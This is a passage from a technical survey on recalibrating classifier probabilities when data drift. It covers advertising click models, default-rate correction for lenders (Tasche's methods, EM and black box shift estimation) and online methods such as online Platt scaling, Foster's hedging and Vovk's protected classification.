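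Pan and colleagues tested on 29 and 30 October, the same days on which both maps harmed Liu's logistic regression, so their Avazu result does not independently confirm Liu's. On their four other datasets (loans, insurance claims and two more advertising logs), both maps lowered the corresponding error. Recalibration may therefore do harm less often than the Avazu results suggest.

Recalibration is much safer when the original error is large and persistent. A case study in *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026) uses seven days of advertising data from Criteo. The model trained on five days of data with nine-tenths of the non-clicks removed, so its average prediction on the last day was 67%, while the click rate was 26%. Calibration maps fitted on the sixth day gave these results on the seventh:

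| Correction | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Formula for the removed non-clicks | 0.032 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0080 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0015 |

The sampling error was the same on both days, so a one-day-old map could remove it. Any change in traffic between the two days was tiny by comparison. But the data include only one test day, so they cannot show how long the map would have kept working.

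In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) corrected another large error in a live test at Microsoft Ads. Their model predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search, as judged by relevance labels rather than clicks. Its ECE was below 0.02 for all candidate ads but about 0.08 for those that passed the filters before the auction. The filters used information that the score lacked, and the ads that passed were less likely to be relevant than other ads with the same scores.

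Somani and colleagues fitted one isotonic map on about 500,000 ads that had passed the filters in an earlier week. In a 20-day test in two regions, the map reduced ECE before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The platform showed 3% and 9% fewer ads, the click rate rose by 1% and 2%, and revenue did not change significantly. A map that was at least several days old could still work well here because the filters kept producing the same kind of error.

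Using a calibration map can also change the data used to fit the next one. As Somani and colleagues point out, McMahan and Muralidharan showed that recalibrating on the ads that win auctions can lead to a cycle, because each new map changes which ads win. Liu's maps didn't change the data, because the ads users saw were already fixed in the log.

The Avazu log is also too short to show slow drift or establish a weekly pattern. Only Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday occur twice in its ten days. A log covering several months could be used to test twelve-hour windows on new dates and compare them with maps fitted on the same weekday a week earlier. It could also show whether the error eventually grows with time since training, as the hospital models' errors did over several years.

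## Correcting default probabilities before the outcomes are known

A bank that predicts default within a year has to wait a year for new outcomes, while an advertising platform can wait twelve hours. If the bank fits a calibration map on twelve months of loans with complete outcomes, those loans are about 18 months old on average when it starts to use the map. In the LendingClub data, the default rate rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year between the 2013 and 2016 cohorts. At that pace, the map's predictions would be about four percentage points too low on average from the first day, however many loans the bank used.

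Using outcomes as they arrive shortens the delay but can bias the map, as with the unfinished LendingClub loans. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out that the outcomes known so far over-represent whichever class the lender can confirm first. A lender also never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so unless it approves a few such applicants at random, it has no data for the riskiest part of the map.

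A lender may still have an estimate of the overall default rate, from an economic forecast, a stress scenario or its own long-run records. European banks have to use such a figure. The European Banking Authority (EBA) defines calibration as making estimated default probabilities correspond to the long-run average default rate.

### One target rate, several corrections

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies a lender that knows the characteristics of its current borrowers and a target default rate, but not which of them will default. The corrected probabilities have to average to the target, and many corrections meet that condition.

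Suppose half the borrowers are in grade A, with a default probability of 1%, and half are in grade B, with 9%. The average is 5%, and the lender expects it to rise to 10%:

| Correction | Grade A | Grade B | Average | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% | 5% | 0.71 |
| Double each probability | 2% | 18% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Multiply the odds by 2.19 | 2.2% | 17.8% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Add five percentage points | 6% | 14% | 10% | 0.61 |
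| Keep the AUC at 0.71 | 2.4% | 17.6% | 10% | 0.71 |

A lender that rejects applicants with a risk above 15% would reject everyone in grade B under three of the corrections, but no one in that grade if it added five points. The lender cannot tell from the target rate which correction is right, so it has to make an assumption about the drift. A recession might double every borrower's risk, while a rise in fraud might add the same amount to each.

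The base-rate formula relies on one such assumption, that P(X|Y) has stayed fixed. Here it would multiply the odds by 2.11, giving an average default probability of only 9.7%. This is below the target because a change in the base rate alone would also have changed the mix of borrowers, putting 52.1% in grade B. Half the borrowers are still in grade B, so the target and the formula's assumption cannot both be right.

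### Keeping the AUC fixed

Tasche's methods add a second condition, that the model ranks borrowers as well as it did before, as measured by the AUC. The lender cannot measure the new AUC without outcomes, but it can calculate the AUC that a set of probabilities implies. It counts a borrower with a 9% risk as 0.09 of a defaulter and 0.91 of a non-defaulter, then compares the scores of the two groups as usual. Tasche chose the AUC because a change in the base rate alone does not affect it.

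Parametric covariate shift with posterior drift (CSPD) assumes that the new risk is a strictly increasing function of the old one. If outcomes were available, isotonic regression could estimate that function. Without them, Tasche restricts it to a curve with two parameters. The logistic version is Platt scaling on the log odds, except that the lender solves for the intercept and slope that give the target average and the old AUC, rather than fitting them to outcomes. There may be no such pair, or more than one.

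ROC-based quasi moment matching (QMM) avoids that problem by starting from the shape of the ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUC. Tasche assumes the shape that arises when the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow normal distributions with equal variance, c standard deviations apart. The AUC then determines c:

c = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a target rate π, the odds of default for a borrower with score s are

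[π / (1 − π)] × exp(c × Φ⁻¹(F₀(s)) − c²/2)

Here F₀(s) is the share of non-defaulters who score s or lower. With an AUC of 0.802 and a target of 5%, c is 1.2. A borrower with the median score among non-defaulters gets a default probability of 2.5%, and one at their 95th percentile gets 15.6%.

The lender does not know which borrowers will default, so it has to estimate F₀ in repeated steps. It first estimates F₀ from the scores of all borrowers and uses that estimate to calculate each borrower's probability of default. It then re-estimates F₀, giving likely defaulters less weight, and repeats the calculation. The procedure converged in Tasche's example, where the first estimate was close because there were few defaulters.

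The score in that example has 17 possible values, about as many as a credit rating agency has grades. The old default rate is 1%, the target is 5% and the old AUC is 0.802. Tasche deliberately made the new distribution of scores very different from the old one.

| Correction | Average | Implied AUC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate formula | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Multiply probabilities, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
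| Change the intercept to reach the target | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Platt scaling on the probability | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Logistic CSPD | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |
| ROC-based QMM | 4.9% | 0.799 | 0.191 |

The base-rate formula missed the target because a change in the base rate alone could not have produced the new scores. Multiplying the probabilities or changing the intercept reached the target but implied that the model had become far better at separating defaulters from other borrowers. Tasche's methods kept the AUC near 0.80 by drawing the probabilities closer together.

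The last column matters for bank capital. Under the formulas that set a bank's minimum capital, the requirement rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens, as a square root does. For a given average, the requirement is therefore lower when the probabilities are more spread out. By this rough measure, it is 35% higher with logistic CSPD than with an intercept change, which is why Tasche considers methods like logistic CSPD suitably cautious.

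Cautious probabilities are not necessarily accurate. The example has no outcomes for the new borrowers, so it shows only what each assumption implies. The AUC can also rise because a lender starts serving a more varied group. If each kind of borrower is as risky as before, defaulters become easier to pick out, and holding the AUC at its old value would make the probabilities too cautious.

### Estimating the new default rate from applications

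When the lender has no outside figure, it can try to infer the default rate from the new borrowers' characteristics. Saerens and colleagues proposed the expectation-maximisation (EM) method for this. It assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed and works as follows:

1. Start with the old default rate as the estimate.
2. Adjust every borrower's original probability to the current estimate with the base-rate formula.
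3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose 52.1% of the new borrowers are in grade B. The old probabilities for these new borrowers, across all grades, average 5.17%, slightly above the starting rate of 5%. Adjusting the probabilities for a default rate of 5.17% and averaging again gives 5.34%. The estimate keeps rising and settles at 10%, the only default rate consistent with the new mix of grades if P(X|Y) is fixed. This takes dozens of rounds because the grades poorly separate defaulters from other borrowers.

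Saerens and colleagues needed no more than five rounds in a test with a much more accurate model. They trained a neural network on artificial data with classes of equal size and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different base rates. When the true rate was 20%, the average estimate over ten runs was 21.4%. When it was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, so the method corrected for most of the change but not all.

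EM also depends on the model's calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that, with ample data and no drift, EM returns the starting rate only if that rate equals the model's average prediction on the old data. If a lender starts from the observed default rate and its model's predictions are too high on average, EM would show an increase in defaults that never happened. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) write in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that EM with a suitable calibration map fitted beforehand had been the most accurate method of this kind. Their own method did better on images, but it counts each case's most likely class, so it would find no defaults in a portfolio where every borrower's predicted risk is below 50%.

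Black box shift estimation does not need calibrated probabilities. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use only how often the model assigns members of each true class to each predicted class. Among the old loans in the example, 90% of defaulters and 47.9% of non-defaulters were in grade B. If those shares still hold and the new default rate is π, the share h of new borrowers in grade B is

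h = 0.9π + 0.479(1 − π)

so π = (h − 0.479) / 0.421. With h = 0.521, the estimate is again 10%. Lipton and colleagues prove that the method finds the true rate given enough data, provided that P(X|Y) is fixed and the model separates the classes at least a little. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, argues that any estimator of a base rate should meet at least this standard.

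Weak separation makes the estimate noisy. Among 10,000 borrowers, chance typically shifts the share in grade B by half a percentage point, which shifts the estimated default rate by 1.2 points. The actual outcomes of 10,000 borrowers would give the rate to within about 0.3 points.

### When P(X|Y) has changed too

A larger sample cannot remove the error that arises when P(X|Y) changes. The table shows three ways the portfolio might change from a default rate of 5%. The last column is the average of the old probabilities, which is the right estimate of the default rate if only the inputs have changed.

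| Change | Borrowers in grade B | True default rate | Estimate with P(X\|Y) fixed | Estimate with P(Y\|X) fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 52.1% | 10% | 10% | 5.2% |
| More grade B borrowers, same risk in each grade | 60% | 5.8% | 29% | 5.8% |
| Risk doubles in both grades, same mix | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the old probabilities are still correct, but a lender that trusted the estimate of 29% would raise the probability for grade B from 9% to 43%. In the third row, defaults double but the estimate does not change, because the borrowers' characteristics have not changed. P(X|Y) barely changes either. The share of non-defaulters who are in grade B falls from 47.9% to 45.6%, and the share of defaulters who are in grade B stays at 90%.

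Pampari and Ermon proposed a correction for the situation in the second row. It fits the calibration map on old labelled cases, giving more weight to those whose inputs have become more common. The correction needs no new outcomes, but it assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, so it would miss the rise in defaults in the other two rows.

Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption is right, so the lender has to rely on knowledge of how the inputs and outcomes are related. Predicting default is more like prognosis than diagnosis, because inputs such as low income and heavy debts help cause the outcome. That makes a fixed P(Y|X) more plausible in ordinary times, but a recession can change that relationship.

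*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested EM and several other base-rate estimators on Amazon product reviews. The researchers trained on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive ones in samples of 500 under different kinds of simulated drift. Many methods that cope well with a change in the base rate alone were not necessarily reliable under other kinds of drift. If only the inputs change, the researchers expect a plain average of the model's probabilities, as in the last column of the table, to work best, provided the model is calibrated on the new cases. They consider a change in the definition of a positive review the hardest case, and they knew of no estimator designed for it.

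### How much of the LendingClub error was repairable

The September 2026 audit in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* shows how much a lender could improve calibration if it knew the new default rate exactly. The audit's logistic regression, boosted-tree model and random forests, trained on 2013 loans, had an ECE of 0.071 to 0.081 on 2016 loans. Adding one constant to each model's log odds, so that its average prediction equalled the 2016 default rate of 23.3%, lowered ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. The correction could not fix the random forests' predictions being too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.64. But their slope was also below 0.6 on held-out loans from 2013, so drift did not cause this problem.

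The models ranked borrowers slightly better in 2016 than in 2013, with AUCs 0.007 to 0.017 higher, so Tasche's assumption of a stable AUC would have been reasonable here. The audit does not prove that only the base rate changed. When the researchers altered labels to imitate a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, their checks clearly detected only the largest alteration, and only for the random forests.

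In principle, a single number could therefore have corrected most of the calibration error. But that number came from the outcomes of the test loans, and the researchers call the correction "oracle-style" and not deployable. At the start of 2017, a lender waiting for complete outcomes would still have been relying on the 2013 cohort, and matching that cohort's default rate would have barely changed the average prediction.

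Even an imprecise outside forecast of the default rate could have helped. If the frozen models still predicted an average of about 15.6%, which was the 2013 default rate, a forecast of 20% would have cut the average error from 7.7 percentage points to 3.3, and any forecast between 15.6% and 31% would have reduced it. The audit did not test forecasts, and some of the rise in the default rate may reflect the unfinished loans missing from the data, which no economic forecast would have predicted.

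The 2016 applications would have been a poor substitute for a forecast of the default rate. On held-out 2013 loans, the boosted-tree model's Brier score was 0.127, barely better than the 0.132 of a constant prediction. If the model was calibrated on those loans, its average prediction was only about 3.7 percentage points higher for defaulters than for other borrowers. With P(X|Y) fixed, a rise in the default rate from 15.6% to 23.3% would have raised its average prediction by 0.3 points, and a slightly riskier mix of applicants could have had the same effect.

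## Algorithms that recalibrate after every outcome

A lender may wait years for outcomes, but some systems receive each outcome before they make the next prediction. They can update the calibration map after every case, so nobody has to decide when to recalibrate. How quickly old cases lose influence on the map still matters, and it depends on the algorithm's settings.

### Online Platt scaling

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one input, the log odds of the model's prediction. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, therefore update it with a method for online logistic regression, the online Newton step. The intercept *a* starts at 0 and the slope *b* at 1, which leaves every prediction unchanged. After a case with prediction p, corrected probability q and outcome y, the algorithm computes the gradient g of the log loss, adds it to a running 2 × 2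 matrix A, and takes a step:

g = (q − y) × (1, logit(p))

A ← A + g gᵀ

(a, b) ← (a, b) − (1/γ) × A⁻¹ g

Gupta and Ramdas set γ to 0.1 and start A with 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the first case has a prediction of 20%. If the event happens, *a* rises to 0.08 and *b* falls to 0.89, so the next prediction of 20% becomes 23.9%. If it doesn't, the next prediction of 20% becomes 19.1%. When 20% of such cases have the event, these changes roughly cancel out.

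The simple version of Davis's calibration curve used steps of constant size. Here the steps shrink as A grows, but they remain about ten times as large as they would be if the map weighted all past outcomes equally. By a rough calculation for a model that is close to calibrated, the outcomes that determine the map after 5,000 cases are about 500 cases old on average, compared with 2,500 under equal weighting. After 50,000 cases the average age is about 4,600, so the map responds more slowly the longer it is used.

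The guarantee for this algorithm concerns regret, its total log loss minus that of the best fixed Platt map in hindsight. If the model's predictions lie between 1 and 99% and the fixed maps satisfy a² + b² ≤ B², then after T outcomes, for B ≥ 1 and T ≥ 10,

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) × ln T + 1

For B = 2, the average excess is at most 0.094 per case after 5,000 outcomes and 0.0008 after a million. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, however the data drift. But the excess is measured against the best fixed map for the whole stream, and under drift that map may be poor. If a model ranks cases correctly for half the stream and in reverse for the other half, the best fixed map may be nearly flat, and an algorithm could satisfy the bound by forecasting close to the base rate throughout.

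### Reversing a model that has become wrong

Gupta and Ramdas simulated a drift in which this reversal happens. The single input, x, moves upwards over 6,000 cases. The probability of the event switches between 10% and 90% whenever x crosses a multiple of five, and this relation between x and the probability never changes. They trained a logistic regression on the first 1,000 cases, so it learned the pattern only for low values of x and extrapolated wrongly to higher ones.

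Gupta and Ramdas report results for three later stretches of 500 cases. For each stretch, they used the map that the algorithm had reached by the start of that stretch. The error in the table is the average distance between a prediction and the true probability for that case. They could calculate it because they had designed the simulation. This measure is stricter than expected calibration error (ECE) because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

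| Cases | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, online Platt | Error, model alone | Error, online Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501 to 2,000 | 81.2% | 81.7% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3,501 to 4,000 | 43.1% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5,501 to 6,000 | 23.6% | 87.8% | 0.64 | 0.13 |

By the last stretch, the model gave high probabilities mostly to cases without the event. The online map now had a negative slope, which turned high predictions into low ones, and its accuracy was close to the 90% that a perfect forecaster would achieve.

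An increasing map could not have done this, because the best it can do when the order is fully reversed is to give every case the same probability. By the simulation's formula, about 29% of the cases in the last stretch had the event, so a constant forecast of 29% would have been right about 71% of the time, with an average error of about 0.29. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing map, would therefore have repaired much of the damage here, but online Platt scaling repaired more. In the middle stretch, neither the model's ordering of the cases nor its reverse fitted well, and the online map mainly made the predictions less confident.

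Of two other simulations, one lowered the base rate steadily from 95% to 5%, and the other moved the true probabilities from 10% and 90% towards 50%. The model's predictions became worse in both, while the online map followed the change.

### Adding a correction by bins

Even the best Platt map leaves errors if the true relation between scores and frequencies has a different shape. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a second correction based on sorting the online Platt forecasts into ten equal-width bins.

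The simpler version, tracking, replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among all earlier cases in the same bin. If the online map gives 75%, but the event has happened in 85% of the earlier cases with forecasts between 70 and 80%, tracking gives 85%. Because each bin has its own frequency, tracking can give a bin of higher forecasts a lower probability than a bin of lower forecasts, which isotonic regression cannot do. Its weakness under drift is that the oldest case in a bin counts as much as the latest.

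The other version, hedging, sometimes chooses its forecast at random. Within each bin it runs an algorithm that Dean Foster published in 1999, which forecasts only the midpoints 5%, 15%, 25% and so on. If the event has happened between 30 and 40% of the time after forecasts of 35%, the algorithm can safely forecast 35% again. If no midpoint has such a record, it looks for two neighbouring midpoints with errors in opposite directions. Suppose the event has followed 43% of the forecasts of 35% and 39% of the forecasts of 45%. The ranges around these midpoints meet at 40%, so the first record is three points too high and the second is one point too low. The algorithm then forecasts 45% with probability 3/4 and 35% with probability 1/4, so that the expected improvement in one record and the expected worsening of the other cancel out whether or not the event happens.

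For bins of width ε, the expected calibration error after T outcomes with hedging is at most

ε/2 + 2 / (ε√T)

With ten bins, the limit falls from 0.33 after 5,000 outcomes, which is hardly any protection, to 0.07 after a million. Gupta and Ramdas prove no such limit for tracking, but tracking had the lowest calibration error in most of their experiments. Both versions keep nearly all of the online map's ability to separate cases.

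### Calibration without assumptions about the data

Hedging needs randomness because an opponent who can predict a method's next forecast can defeat it. The opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so ECE never falls below 0.5.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run, whatever outcomes an opponent chooses. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but not the forecast about to be drawn. Because the guarantee holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, it covers every kind of drift, including the non-adversarial drift seen in most real populations. It does not require P(X|Y) or P(Y|X) to stay fixed.

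Theorists usually measure the total error after T outcomes, which is T times the ECE with a separate bin for each forecast value. Foster and Vohra's bound on the expected total grows as T^(2/3), so the bound on expected ECE falls as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many outcomes. Nobody improved on the 2/3 exponent for more than two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proved that a slightly smaller one was possible, without giving its value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288.

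In practice the improvement is small. After a million outcomes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and the new bound is about 9,500, ignoring constants. The proof also does not provide an efficient forecasting method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) provides one, but with an unspecified improvement in the exponent.

Chance alone makes any method's total error grow at least as fast as √T, even if the outcomes are fair coin flips. The best lower bound cited in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) grows as T^0.54389, so the best achievable exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663. At 0.544, halving ECE would take 4.6 times as many outcomes, compared with about eight times as many at 0.663.

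Part of the difficulty comes from ECE, which treats forecasts of 30% and 30.1% as unrelated groups. Smooth calibration error changes only gradually as forecasts change, so tiny differences between them have little effect. Its total grows as √T, and the 2026 paper proves that no method can improve on that rate. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) shows that forecasts need not be random under a smoothed measure, even if the opponent sees each one before choosing the outcome.

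### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

These guarantees don't ensure that the forecasts distinguish cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's 1999 algorithm on records of hourly rain in Pittsburgh from 2008 to 2012, without any weather data as inputs. After about 2,000 forecasts, it gave 35% every time, close to the overall frequency of 37%. It was about as well calibrated as its ten possible forecasts allowed, but a constant forecast couldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes more generally that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure.

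Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore set a goal that depends on an existing forecaster's skill. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the refinement score, which is the uncertainty minus the resolution. The refinement score is the Brier score the forecaster would have had if each forecast value had equalled the event's observed frequency on the occasions when that value was forecast. A method "calibeats" the forecaster if its Brier score is no higher than the forecaster's refinement score, apart from a small term. Apart from that term, the method then beats the forecaster's Brier score by at least the forecaster's squared calibration error (*Proper Calibeating*, 2026).

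For the forty invented cases from the first section, the Brier score was 0.19, of which 0.075 was calibration error. Removing that error would leave a score of 0.115, which is the target for an online method. The isotonic map reached this score on the data used to fit it, but an online method has to approach it while making each prediction before seeing the outcome.

Tracking achieves this because a running average soon becomes nearly as good as the final one. When the k-th case arrives in a bin, using the average so far instead of the final average adds at most 1/k to the total squared error. Over n cases in a bin, the added error is at most 1 + ln n. With ten bins of 1,000 cases each, it is at most 79 in total, or 0.008 per case.

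Calibeating by itself does not guarantee calibration. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) prove that a method can achieve both an ECE of at most ε and a Brier score at most ε² above the original forecaster's after a number of outcomes proportional to 1/ε³, and that no method can improve on this rate. Earlier methods needed 1/ε⁸ and then 1/ε⁴. For an ECE of 0.01, going from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³ reduces the number of outcomes from 100 million to a million, ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues also achieve calibration and calibeating together at nearly the same rate if the original forecaster uses a limited number of distinct values.

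### How a long-run guarantee can hide bad stretches

All these guarantees concern totals or averages over the whole stream. Suppose a model gives everyone a probability of 10%, and the event occurs in none of the first 5,000 cases and 20% of the next 5,000. The model is perfectly calibrated over all 10,000 cases, even though its predictions are 10 percentage points too high in the first half and 10 points too low in the second. Testing on a random split of the data hides drift in the same way, because it mixes early and late cases.

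Even if errors in different periods could not cancel, a low average error would still allow long failures. An ECE of 0.01 over a million cases is compatible with an error of 50 percentage points for 20,000 cases in a row. At a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the probabilities would be badly wrong for a year, and the guarantee would still hold. Operators who need accurate probabilities every month have to check each month separately.

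### Betting against the model

*Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) updates the correction differently, by treating recalibration as a bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the model at the odds its probabilities imply. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 20% and a correction gives it 40%. A gambler who bets according to the correction multiplies the capital by 40/20 = 2 if the event happens and by 60/80 = 0.75 if it doesn't.

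The logarithm of the gambler's capital equals the amount by which the corrected forecasts have reduced the model's total log loss. A betting strategy that makes money therefore produces better forecasts than the model's, as Vovk (2021) explains in *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting*.

The gambler does not know in advance which correction will win, so the method spreads the capital over a family of them. They have the same form as Platt scaling, with an intercept of −1, 0 or 1 and a slope of 0.5, 1 or 2, which gives nine maps. The algorithm works as follows:

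1. Give a weight π to the original model and the rest to the map that changes nothing.
2. Before each forecast, take a share J of the weight on every map and spread it equally over all the maps. Leave the original model's weight alone.
3. Forecast the weighted average of all the probabilities.
4. After the outcome, multiply each weight by the probability that its forecast gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

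Without the second step, jumping, a map that had been wrong for thousands of cases would have almost no weight left and would regain it very slowly when drift made the map right. Vovk and colleagues run the method with three jumping rates at once (1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000), so users don't need to know how fast the data drift.

A small example uses three maps with a slope of 1, a π of 0.5 and an unrealistically high J of 0.3. The model predicts 20% each time. An intercept of −1 turns this into 8.4%, and an intercept of 1 turns it into 40.5%.

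| Case | Weight on model | No change | Lower | Higher | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 20.4% | Event |
| 2 | 48.9% | 32.5% | 6.6% | 12.0% | 21.7% | Event |
| 3 | 45.1% | 26.5% | 7.3% | 21.2% | 23.5% | No event |

Before the first case, jumping moves 5% of the weight to each of the two new maps. The first case is an event, which multiplies the weight on the higher map by 0.405 and the weight on the model by 0.2, so the higher map's share rises after rescaling. A second event raises it again. The third case is a non-event, which reverses part of this gain, and the next forecast would be 22.1%. The gambler's capital after the three outcomes is 1.06.

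### A bounded cost

The weight π on the original model corresponds to money that the gambler never stakes, so the capital can never fall below π. The total log loss can therefore exceed the original model's by at most ln(1/π), no matter how long the stream is. With π = 0.5, this limit is 0.69, or 0.00002 per case over 35,000 cases. Online Platt scaling's bound also limits the excess loss relative to the original model, but that limit grows with the logarithm of T.

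Vovk and colleagues also compare their method with an imaginary forecaster who always knows which of the nine maps to use next. Each time this forecaster switches maps, the method may fall further behind in log loss, by about ln 8 + ln N if the jumping rate suits a stream of N cases. For 35,000 cases, that is 12.5 per switch, so a switch is worthwhile if it saves, for example, more than 0.01 per case over 1,250 cases. This benchmark suits drift better than a single fixed map, but it still concerns log loss and does not guarantee calibration.

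All nine maps are increasing, and so is any weighted average of them. With these maps, the method could not have reversed the model in Gupta and Ramdas's simulation. Vovk and colleagues note that a negative slope is possible in principle but did not include one.

### When the base rate quadrupled

The main test uses 45,211 telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits between 2008 and 2013. The records are in chronological order, so the drift is real. The first 10,000 calls served as training data, and 3.5% of them led to a sale. The rate was 14% in the remaining 35,211 calls, with a steep rise towards the end.

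Petej repeated the test with a random forest of 1,000 trees:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.861 | 0.118 | 0.589 |
| With protection | 0.871 | 0.091 | 0.363 |

A constant forecast of 14% would have had a log loss of 0.405 and a Brier score of 0.120. The uncorrected forest had a much worse log loss than that and a barely better Brier score. With protection, the forest was clearly better than the constant forecast on both measures. The family of maps suits a change of this size, since a slope of 0.5 alone turns a prediction of 3.5% into 16%.

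In the original test, protection also raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.692 to 0.898. A fixed increasing map cannot improve the ranking of cases, but protection changes its map over time. As sales became more common, the map gave later clients higher probabilities than earlier clients with the same score. This raised the AUC, which compares clients from the whole period. This effect did not improve the ranking of clients called on the same day, so it would not have helped the bank choose whom to call that day.

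An experiment by Vovk and colleagues supports this explanation. They shuffled the clients' characteristics, which made the model's inputs useless, but protection still gave good results because the order of the outcomes was informative enough by itself.

The improvement was also smaller when the algorithm received only every hundredth outcome. On data about whether electricity prices in New South Wales would go up or down, protection reduced the random forest's errors from 9,184 to 5,846 when the algorithm received every outcome, but it improved the AUC only marginally when the algorithm received one in a hundred.

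### One-off and repeated correction compared directly

Petej also compared protection with Gupta and Ramdas's methods, using their code and four public datasets on bank marketing, credit default, customers leaving a bank (churn) and fetal health. The table shows the average calibration error over two datasets and three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, random forest and boosted trees).

| Correction | Bank and credit | Churn and fetal |
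|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| One-off Platt scaling | 0.036 | 0.085 |
| Windowed Platt scaling | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Online Platt scaling with tracking | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Protection alone | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging and protection | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The one-off map achieved 70% of online Platt scaling's error reduction on the bank and credit datasets, but only 15% on churn and fetal. For the random forest on churn, the one-off map did not reduce the error, while online Platt scaling cut it by a third. Online Platt scaling had the lower error in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier.

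Windowed Platt scaling refits its map at intervals, every 500 cases for most of these datasets. Despite the method's name, each refit uses every outcome so far rather than a moving window, so old cases count as much as new ones. Online Platt scaling gives recent cases more weight, which probably explains much of its advantage on churn and fetal, where its error was half that of windowed Platt scaling.

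Protection alone did worse than online Platt scaling, perhaps because it combines only nine fixed maps. Adding protection to hedging halved the remaining error. Bins may leave errors that depend on when a case arrives, and protection can respond to those.

Gupta and Ramdas created the drift in these datasets artificially by sorting the rows roughly by age for the bank data, by sex for credit, by location for churn, and by a measure called acceleration for fetal health. For the bank data, they trained on the first 1,000 clients in order of age, fitted the one-off map on the next 1,000, and tested on everyone else. Few real populations change so much while a model is in use, so one-off correction may look worse here than it would in practice. The algorithms also received each outcome immediately, whereas a real lender would wait months or longer to learn of a default.

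The error measure may favour tracking. It groups forecasts into ten bins and compares the average forecast with the average outcome in each bin over all test cases so far, so early and late errors can cancel. Tracking adjusts its forecasts to averages over the same history, in bins of the same width. Gupta and Ramdas obtained similar results with bins half and twice as wide, but they changed the method's bins along with the measure's, so the widths still matched. Measuring the error separately for each stretch of 500 cases would be a harder test.

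When the researchers shuffled the same datasets, which removed the drift, the methods differed less, but tracking was still best. Part of its advantage therefore evidently comes from correcting errors that a Platt curve cannot fit.

### Models that already learn from every case

Recalibration can help even classifiers that retrain themselves after every outcome. Petej added protection to eight such classifiers from the software library River, on a dataset about phishing and another about kinds of image. Log loss fell in all sixteen comparisons, and the average fell from 0.260 to 0.238 for phishing and from 0.718 to 0.659 for images.

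One classifier, whose log loss was about six times that of the others, accounted for more than 80% of the fall in average log loss on the image data. The other seven improved by at most 6%. On the phishing data, the gains were largest for methods with no special treatment of drift or only a simple one. Two of these improved by about 20%, and two others by less than 1%. Recalibrating after every outcome can therefore still help a model that retrains continuously, though often only a little.

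### Isotonic maps that update after every outcome

Isotonic maps are harder to learn online than Platt maps because they have many more values to learn. *Online Isotonic Regression* (2016) shows that, for most standard online methods, regret against the best fixed isotonic map can grow in proportion to the number of outcomes, T, in the worst case, so the average excess error never disappears. These methods include refitting the map on all past cases before each prediction. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret for squared error grows only slightly faster than T^(1/3), which is still much faster than the ln T of online Platt scaling. After a million outcomes, T^(1/3) is 100 and ln T is 14, although the two results use different losses and constants.

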